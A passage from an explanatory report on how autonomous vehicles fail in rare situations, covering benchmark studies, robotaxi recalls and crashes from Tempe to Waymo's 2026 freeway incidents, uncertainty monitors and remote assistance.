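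Over three stages of training, ReCogDrive's score on a standard benchmark of ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but its gain for stationary cars, measured at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 points to 3.3.

### Repairing the failure with a little training

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to train ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning was unpromising because it can only reward responses the model already produces sometimes. In a trial with 32 attempts per scene, it would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3% of scenes.

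The researchers instead wrote the correct response for each hazardous scene themselves. They kept the recorded path but changed the speed so that the vehicle stopped one metre before the object, or braked as hard as it could if that was impossible. A third of the training examples were hazardous scenes. Another third had the same objects placed outside the vehicle's path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object, and the rest were ordinary scenes. Training took 276 update steps and changed only the part of the network that produces the path.

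Averaged over all objects and distances, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the ordinary driving score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also learned to brake for animals, which the training had not included, and the gain for them rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

This result supports the idea that the same cautious response can work in many rare situations. ReCogDrive did not need a separate set of examples for each kind of animal. But the training taught only one behaviour, braking for something in the path, and nearly half the plans in the real scenes were still unsafe. This training would not teach a model to follow a police officer's gestures.

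### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Waymo's test uses rare events that its vehicles actually recorded. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 driving segments in *WOD-E2E*, showing events such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and people directing traffic at roadworks. To estimate how rare such scenes are, they applied their selection method to 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total.

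The test is open-loop. Scoring a plan by its average distance from the recorded path can penalise a safe alternative, as in the earlier delivery van example, or reward a dangerous plan.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and a fallen motorcyclist lies 25 metres ahead. The recorded driver moves 2.5 metres to the left, passes at the same speed, and returns to the lane. One model's plan continues straight ahead and would run over the motorcyclist. Another model plans to brake steadily and stop after 20 metres.

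| Time | Straight ahead: distance from recorded path | Stopping: distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 s | 2.5 m | 5.6 m |
| 3 s | 2.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 4 s | 0 m | 20 m |
| 5 s | 0 m | 30 m |
| Average | 1.0 m | 13.7 m |

By this measure, the plan that hits the motorcyclist is almost 14 times as good as the one that stops.

Waymo asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A model's plan gets the rating of a path it closely matches. Three seconds into the plan, the tolerance for a fast-moving car is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise, and it is wider at five seconds. Beyond that, the score falls tenfold each time the error grows by another full tolerance. The final score averages the best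 matches at three and five seconds and is never lower than 4.

If the raters gave the recorded swerve 10 and a stop 9, the stopping plan would score 9. The straight plan would score about 0.2 at three seconds and 10 at five, when it is back on the recorded path, for an average of 5.1. This assumes that the third rated path resembles neither plan. The stopping plan now ranks higher, as it should, and the straight plan falls below 6, Waymo's minimum for a safe path. But the result depends on which paths the raters saw. If none of the three had been a stop, the stopping plan would score 4, and the straight plan, which runs over the motorcyclist, would again score higher.

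Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures among 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge. For example, the model WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths, but its rater score was well below those of most other entries.

Neither measure shows what happens once a car carries out its plan. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that extra open-loop training raised AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop simulation from 35.6% to 74.9%. Closed-loop training reduced it to 12.3%.

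### What these tests leave out

The systems in Fail2Drive and ReactBench-AD are research models, and their failure rates don't apply to robotaxis. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, for example, received only a single front-camera image in ReactBench-AD. Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensor and check every path before following it. The results with run-time checks suggest that such checks can prevent some of these failures. Incidents on public roads provide more direct evidence about deployed systems.

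The standard version of CARLA reuses a small set of objects and includes pedestrians only when a scenario needs them, so a model can learn to treat any pedestrian as a warning. Part of the performance drop on Fail2Drive therefore comes from relying on patterns specific to CARLA, which a model trained on real roads would not have learned. Individual runs are also unreliable. When Bulat and colleagues ran the same command twice, they got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

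A standard object detector found 99.3% of the objects inserted in ReactBench-AD, which suggests that models don't ignore them just because they look artificial. Three of the models also did badly with real stationary vehicles, in scenes where the researchers altered only the self-driving car's reported speed. None of the three produced a safe plan when the stationary vehicle was a second or less away, and at two seconds only 23% to 29% of plans were safe.

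ReactBench-AD is itself an open-loop test that evaluates one plan at a time. A car on the road would plan again a fraction of a second later and might then brake harder. The test can't show how often that later reaction would come in time.

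## Robotaxis in service: roadworks, police signals, school buses and floods

Much of what the public knows about how robotaxis fail in service comes from recalls. When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, US law requires it to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software that the company sends to its own cars. The recall count includes every vehicle that ran the faulty software, though only a few may have malfunctioned. The company's description of the defect is usually only a few sentences long, so outsiders often have to infer which stage of the driving system failed.

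Crash investigators can get much closer to the cause because they have the vehicle's data. Their most detailed account is of a test car from 2018.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 report:

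| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
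| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph. Hard braking would have stopped it within roughly 30 metres, but the software failed to predict her path. It worked out an object's direction from its previous positions but discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary although she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a forecast, the software assumed that anything labelled a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it might have mispredicted her path even with the correct label.

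Uber had programmed the car's planning software to wait one second before any emergency response, because false alarms were causing needless hard braking. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and in that case it was programmed only to sound a warning and slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking about four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the changes worked in the case that prompted them, which is an easier test than a new situation.

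### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks in 2026 is a better test of whether fixes work, because its cars went back to the same kind of road after each fix.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
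| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway restrictions; new software from 16 June; return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | A further update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | California restricted freeway driving on 11 November; Waymo then paused it nationwide |

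The spring incidents led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the incidents to its vehicles failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is an error of perception, whereas a system with the wrong priorities could detect the cones correctly and still choose a path between them.

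The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said "the lanes were kind of all merging" on the approach. That suggests how the second error could arise, though this is an inference. As traffic squeezes together before a closure, every open path brings the car close to other vehicles, while the lane behind the cones is empty. A planner that penalises closeness to moving vehicles more than crossing a line of cones will steer the car into the empty lane.

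The June software addressed both explanations. Waymo improved the recognition of roadworks, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. It also took steps to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more if a car got into one.

On 5 November, almost five months after the update meant to improve recognition of closed lanes, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Recognition was still part of the problem: the recall notice that followed, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Another update on 6 November was supposed to "reduce exposure" to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into one three days later.

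This may be partly because closures vary so much. Crews arrange different combinations of cones, barrels, signs and trucks around different ramps and merges, so software that handles earlier layouts may still fail on later ones. Cars that share software also tend to make the same mistakes. Usually few human drivers misread any one closure, but three robotaxis misread the same one on US 101. A fleet could in principle use the first car's mistake to warn the others, but any warning Waymo sent that day didn't keep them out.

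California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's order applied only in California, but by 17 November Waymo had also stopped freeway trips elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where Waymo had offered these trips.

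Waymo replied that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents" and that nobody was hurt on US 101, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company also cited its low rate of serious crashes. That rate is relevant to Waymo's overall safety, but it doesn't answer the DMV's concern about cars repeatedly entering places where people work on foot.

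Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for police signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, cites a press report that gave 3,871, but that number is from the earlier freeway recall. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes. Until then the cars stayed off freeways, except for tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably handles roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date.

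### A police car and a hidden officer

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incident, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A Waymo car tried to get past. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

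The car's sensors probably detected the patrol car, since the Waymo was steering around it. The software more likely misinterpreted the patrol car's movement. Drivers normally overtake a slow vehicle if there is room, but an officer who weaves across every lane is signalling everyone to stay back. Software that only predicts the patrol car's path and looks for a gap may find one on the shoulder. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only for cars that detected they might be in a construction zone, so it may not have covered a traffic break on an open freeway.

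The second November recall concerns how Waymo's cars respond to officers who direct traffic by hand. The cars stopped when signalled to, but might not stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

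This suggests that perception and planning worked while the officer was visible, but that the software dropped the instruction once the officer was hidden. A human driver assumes that a signal to stop still applies after a truck passes in front of the person who gave it. If this reading is right, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had just held. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November. Its effect is hard to judge from outside because such encounters are uncommon and only a few weeks have passed since then.

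### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a planning rule that kept the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and the rule then made it drive on. The car had detected the bus, and the rule had not caused this problem before the release.

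The first incident Waymo traced to this fault took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past the bus. Engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company also claimed that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

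Officials of the Austin school district counted at least five more incidents after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo maintained that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix.

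That majority is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds, because only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. Suppose, as a made-up example, there had been 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 18 in the 36 or so school weeks since. Nearly two-thirds would have come after the repair, although the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. A larger fleet would change the calculation again. Still, the update did not solve the whole problem, since incidents continued.

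The later incidents may also have another cause. Waymo's recall describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too soon. NHTSA's information request to Waymo defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly, to include passing a bus that has only begun to extend its stop arm. A car that fails to detect the arm starting to extend and never slows down would count as an incident, but the November 2025 repair would not correct that failure.

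### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at a lower speed.

The car seems to have detected the water, so the error was probably in planning. It could not reliably measure the depth, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of muddy water much better than the road underneath. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, but the car has to stop for deep water because it can lose control even if it enters more slowly. The Alpamayo models in ReactBench-AD made a similar mistake when they identified a pedestrian in the way but planned to slow down too little.

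Waymo first narrowed its cars' operational design domain without changing how they drove. On the day of the incident, it began using weather-based controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. When NHTSA acknowledged it in May, Waymo was still developing a permanent fix.

Such a restriction works only if the operator can tell where water will collect and acts before it does. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking traffic at the flooded corner of Oak and Cole Streets in San Francisco and another disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., and it was still paused at 3 p.m. The company said it had followed the storm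 in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road.

These two cars were stranded even though the operator was already monitoring the storm. This doesn't prove that the April remedy failed, because the remedy applied to higher-speed roads and at least one of the cars was at an ordinary city junction. Stranded robotaxis also obstruct other road users, as happened in San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025.

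### Cruise's pedestrian crash

Investigators documented a failure by Waymo's American rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, in much more detail. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

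The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the car's data for Cruise, found that the software had detected a collision but misidentified it as a side impact. The car therefore moved to clear the lane, which is sensible after a minor side impact but in this case made the injuries worse. As in Tempe, an error in perception led to an error in planning, but here the failure began after the first impact.

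Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. The change was never properly tested in driverless service, because California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its first crash reports. Without the car's video, regulators could have recorded the case as a collision caused by a human driver, followed by a prompt stop.

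### The limits of incident records

Incident records are good evidence of the kinds of mistake a system can make, but much weaker evidence of how often it makes them. A single recurrence after an update is enough to show that the repair was incomplete.

Waymo's freeway filings mention at least 13 incursions between 11 April and 18 May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, two periods of just over five weeks. These counts don't show whether the cars improved, because the public record doesn't include the closures they handled correctly. The failure rate would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.2% if the cars met 1,000 closures in the spring and 5,000 in the autumn, but would have hardly changed if they met equal numbers. Total mileage would be a poor substitute for the number of closures, because most freeway miles contain no roadworks.

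NHTSA requires operators to report certain crashes, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that drives through roadworks or past a school bus without hitting anything. The public learns of such incidents from police, passers-by with phones, and the operator's own monitoring. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so a city without them could have just as many violations and report far fewer.

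Comparisons between companies are even weaker. A company that monitors its cars closely and recalls them promptly can have a longer record than one that does neither. Published crash reports also differ in detail. In 2025, NHTSA published the written descriptions in Waymo's crash reports but, at Tesla's request, withheld those in Tesla's robotaxi crash reports as confidential.

Less information is often available about robotaxi incidents outside the US. In August 2025, a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, who escaped unhurt. The case resembles Waymo's incursions into roadworks. News reports described the pit and the rescue, but not whether the car had missed the barriers, misjudged the drop or followed an outdated map.

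## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back

In many of the incidents described so far, the car kept driving normally even though its software had misinterpreted the scene. If a self-driving system could detect when its output was unreliable, it could slow down, request help or stop. Engineers have several ways to measure that unreliability, but all of them miss some failures. These responses also help only if they are safer than continuing to drive, and that isn't guaranteed.

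### Uncertainty that data can remove

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from facts the sensors can't detect, and it remains however much data the developers collect. A mattress on the road causes epistemic uncertainty if no training recording contains one. Uncertainty about whether an oncoming driver will slow down beside a parked van is largely aleatoric, because drivers act differently in situations that look the same.

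*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats whether a sensor fails on a given occasion as aleatoric uncertainty and the sensor's failure rate as epistemic uncertainty. It assigns the best sensor in its example a failure probability of 1/1002, the value Laplace's rule of succession gives after 1,000 trials without a failure. A million such trials would lower the estimate to about one in a million without any change in the sensor.

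The distinction affects what developers should do next. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor on a test vehicle flagged a familiar type of object behaving in an unfamiliar way. Once the researchers added the recording to the training data, the monitor stopped flagging the scene. That shows the scene had become familiar, but not that the vehicle would handle it well. With aleatoric uncertainty, the car has to allow for either outcome.

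### Disagreement among several networks

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks give similar answers where training examples are plentiful, but their answers may differ where examples are sparse, because little in the training constrains them there.

Suppose five networks estimate the chance that the oncoming car will yield. If they give 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, the estimates nearly agree, and the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. If they give 5%, 20%, 40%, 90% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the spread suggests that the training data didn't cover this case.

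The networks can also agree when they are wrong, because they were trained on the same recordings and may make the same mistakes. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that hidden vehicles may cause no disagreement, since a quiet street is easy to predict even if a car is about to emerge from behind a truck. Responding to uncertainty has improved driving only slightly so far. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule based on the planner's uncertainty raised its driving score in simulation by 1.7%.

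### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection measures how unusual the input is. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and similar images usually get similar features. A common method stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new image's features are from the fifth-nearest stored list. If the distance is large, the image is probably unfamiliar.

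However, unfamiliar images aren't always the ones a detector gets wrong. An odd billboard may be harmless, while a detector may miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this on general photographs in which a standard detector found 64.3% of the people. They set each monitor to reject about 5% of the images the detector handled correctly. In the images the distance method accepted, the detector still found only 65.1% of the people.

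Their own monitor, trained to predict missed people, compares the detector's features with those of a general-purpose vision network. It raised the figure to 84.5%. But on drawings, paintings and other unusual images, the detector found an average of only 34.2% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% for the distance method. So the large gain that training on known failures brought on familiar images almost disappeared on unfamiliar ones.

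### Checking whether predictions came true

A car that predicts where its neighbours will be in one second can compare the forecast with their real positions a second later. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on a statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up the evidence from successive errors:

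S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here e_t is the latest prediction error, and f and g are the probability densities of such errors in familiar and unfamiliar traffic, respectively. An error more typical of unfamiliar traffic raises the score S, and any other error lowers it, though never below zero. The system raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

In a made-up example, errors average 2 metres in familiar traffic and 3 metres in unfamiliar traffic, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both. The logarithm then simplifies to e_t − 2.5. Starting from zero, errors of 4.0, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2 metres raise the score to 1.5, 2.6, 4.0 and 5.7, so a threshold of 5 triggers an alarm at the fourth error. After a single error of 4 metres, ordinary errors would soon bring the score back to zero.

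The table shows how the choice of threshold plays out with ten checks a second, using a standard approximation:

| Threshold b | Average delay before a correct alarm | Average driving time between false alarms, one car | False alarms per hour, 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 second | 1.6 minutes | 115,000 |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 3.9 hours | 760 |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 24 days | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but a car travelling at 40 km/h covers another 11 metres before the alarm. The system also misses more unfamiliar situations, because some end before the score reaches 15. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent than in the table, which was calculated as if successive errors were independent.

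Guo and Su found that ordinary prediction errors fall into two groups, with larger errors in more complex traffic, so a single threshold suits neither. Their version estimates which group currently applies and adjusts the threshold. In simulated sequences that switched between the groups, this cut the average detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2, with both versions calibrated to the same false-alarm level. It took 5.1 milliseconds to run, compared with 38.7 for a set of networks. However, they created unfamiliar traffic by altering recorded paths in ways that mislead the predictor, so they did not test the method on unfamiliar situations such as meeting a burning car.

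Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) show the same trade-off in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*. They added a speed error of about 5 m/s to objects in real traffic recordings. Their monitor caught 23.4% of the altered objects at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 52.9% at a rate of 5%. At the setting that caught 95%, it also flagged 52.8% of the normal objects.

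Half of the test objects were faulty, a far larger share than a car would meet on the road. If one object in a thousand were faulty, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine, even at the 1% setting.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A classifier's confidence usually measures how well a label fits compared with the other available labels. Suppose a network has labels only for pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles, and its raw scores for a mattress are 4, 1 and 0. The usual conversion into probabilities labels the mattress a pedestrian with 94% confidence, because "pedestrian" fits better than the other two labels and there is no label for "none of these". A detector can also report an empty road without indicating any uncertainty, which Zimmermann and colleagues call a silent failure.

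An alarm that caught every perception error would still miss errors in planning. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its simulated collisions.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, monitor the car's action. A vision-language model watches the first part of a clip, decides whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and compares that answer with what the car did. The clips include a car that brakes for a stop sign printed on a billboard, and one that drives over a fire hose in use.

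The monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions (77%) and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 correct ones (12%). A simpler version that used only the video caught 59 and raised 9 false alarms. In a closely related run, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are generally more dangerous.

These results may overstate how well the monitor works, because all the clips were computer-generated and Adejumo and colleagues used the same clips to choose the wording of their instructions. The monitor also took a median of 47 seconds per clip, far too slow for a moving car. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids that delay by using a vision-language model only to label training scenes. A small network learns from the labels and runs ten times a second. Its warning switches on at one threshold and off at another, so it doesn't flicker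 when the score hovers near either one.

### Slowing down and keeping a wider margin

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down. Slowing from 40 to 20 km/h cuts the stopping distance under moderate braking from about 21 metres to 5. It also gives the sensors more time to collect data and some planners time to switch to slower reasoning. Slowing isn't always enough, as the flooded road showed, and drivers behind may not expect it.

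The car can also keep further away from whatever it is unsure about. Suppose the chance that a pedestrian will step into its path must be at most about 2%. If the car's sideways forecasts have a standard deviation of half a metre, the pedestrian's predicted position must be about 1 metre clear of the path, or about 2 metres if the standard deviation is 1 metre. A forecast that understates its error leaves too small a margin, which is why Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, argue that vehicles should calibrate their uncertainty as well as measure it.

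On a narrow street, a wider margin may leave no room to pass. The car then has to wait, and if the obstruction doesn't clear, it needs help.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests from a car's software, which can accept or reject their advice, but they don't watch the cars continuously. The typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad, and a person also needs time to understand the scene. Remote advice can therefore help a waiting car much more than one that is about to crash.

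Waymo's remote assistance workers don't steer its vehicles. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an inquiry into seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the driving depends on them.

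The companies also told the inquiry that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In response, the report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This case shows that the car's own check can fail, though not how often.

### Stopping as a hazard

If help doesn't come, or the connection fails, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition. Several companies told Markey's office that this typically means pulling over at the side of the road. The car has to find and reach a place to stop without advice, in a situation it has just failed to resolve. If it can't, it may stop in a live lane, where it can block traffic or emergency crews. Pulling over can also cause harm, as it did in Cruise's pedestrian crash.

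*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what firefighters do when a robotaxi is in their way. They try to direct it with hand signals, then contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't reposition the car, the company may release it to the crew, who move it themselves. All of this takes firefighters away from the emergency.

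### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asked a remote agent to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The city's records and a later filing by Waymo (2026) with the state's utilities regulator give the sequence:

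| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks it and delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking a fire unit; one is still on hold ten minutes later |
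| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The company notes that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while SFMTA found records of at least four.

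SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. SFMTA says its records probably miss many cases, but also that it is hard to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut.

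Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. To illustrate the staffing problem, suppose that cars ask for help independently and that an average of 49 requests are open at once. The number would typically vary by about 7, the square root of 49, so a team of 70 would almost always have someone free. During a power cut, however, the requests are not independent, because hundreds of cars meet dark traffic signals in the same few hours.

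A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests to agents about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking an area in effect raises the threshold for requesting help. This keeps the cars moving, but some will cross junctions where an agent might have told them to wait.

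SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies, including plans for earthquakes and communications failures. If a disaster cut the data links, marking the blackout area would be little help, because the cars could get no advice and each would have to find a safe place to stop on its own.

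## Adding general knowledge and explicit reasoning

A car that detects an unfamiliar situation still has to decide how to respond. People often do this using knowledge that has little to do with driving. Yu and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows down when a ball rolls into the street because a child may run after it. Driving logs contain few such moments, but text and images on the internet contain a great deal about balls and children, as well as fires, floods and police officers. Developers hope that a network trained first on that material and then on driving will use this general knowledge on the road.

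Driving logs also record what a driver did but not why, so developers add written explanations. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes a dataset from the self-driving company Motional with 20,000 clips of rare events, about 105 hours selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. Its 247,000 annotations describe where things are, why a decision suits the scene, and what risks the alternatives would have carried. Because the annotations are added after the event, an explanation can give a good reason for the driver's action that was not the driver's actual reason.

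### From camera images to a path

Nvidia's Alpamayo models are an example of vision-language-action models that use this training. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the first version, Alpamayo-R1, receives two seconds of video from each of four cameras, the car's recent movements and a text command. An image encoder converts the video into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside text. The language model, which has about 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), then generates a short explanation, one word or word fragment at a time. If there is a mattress in the lane, the explanation might be that the car should slow down and move left because an object is blocking the way.

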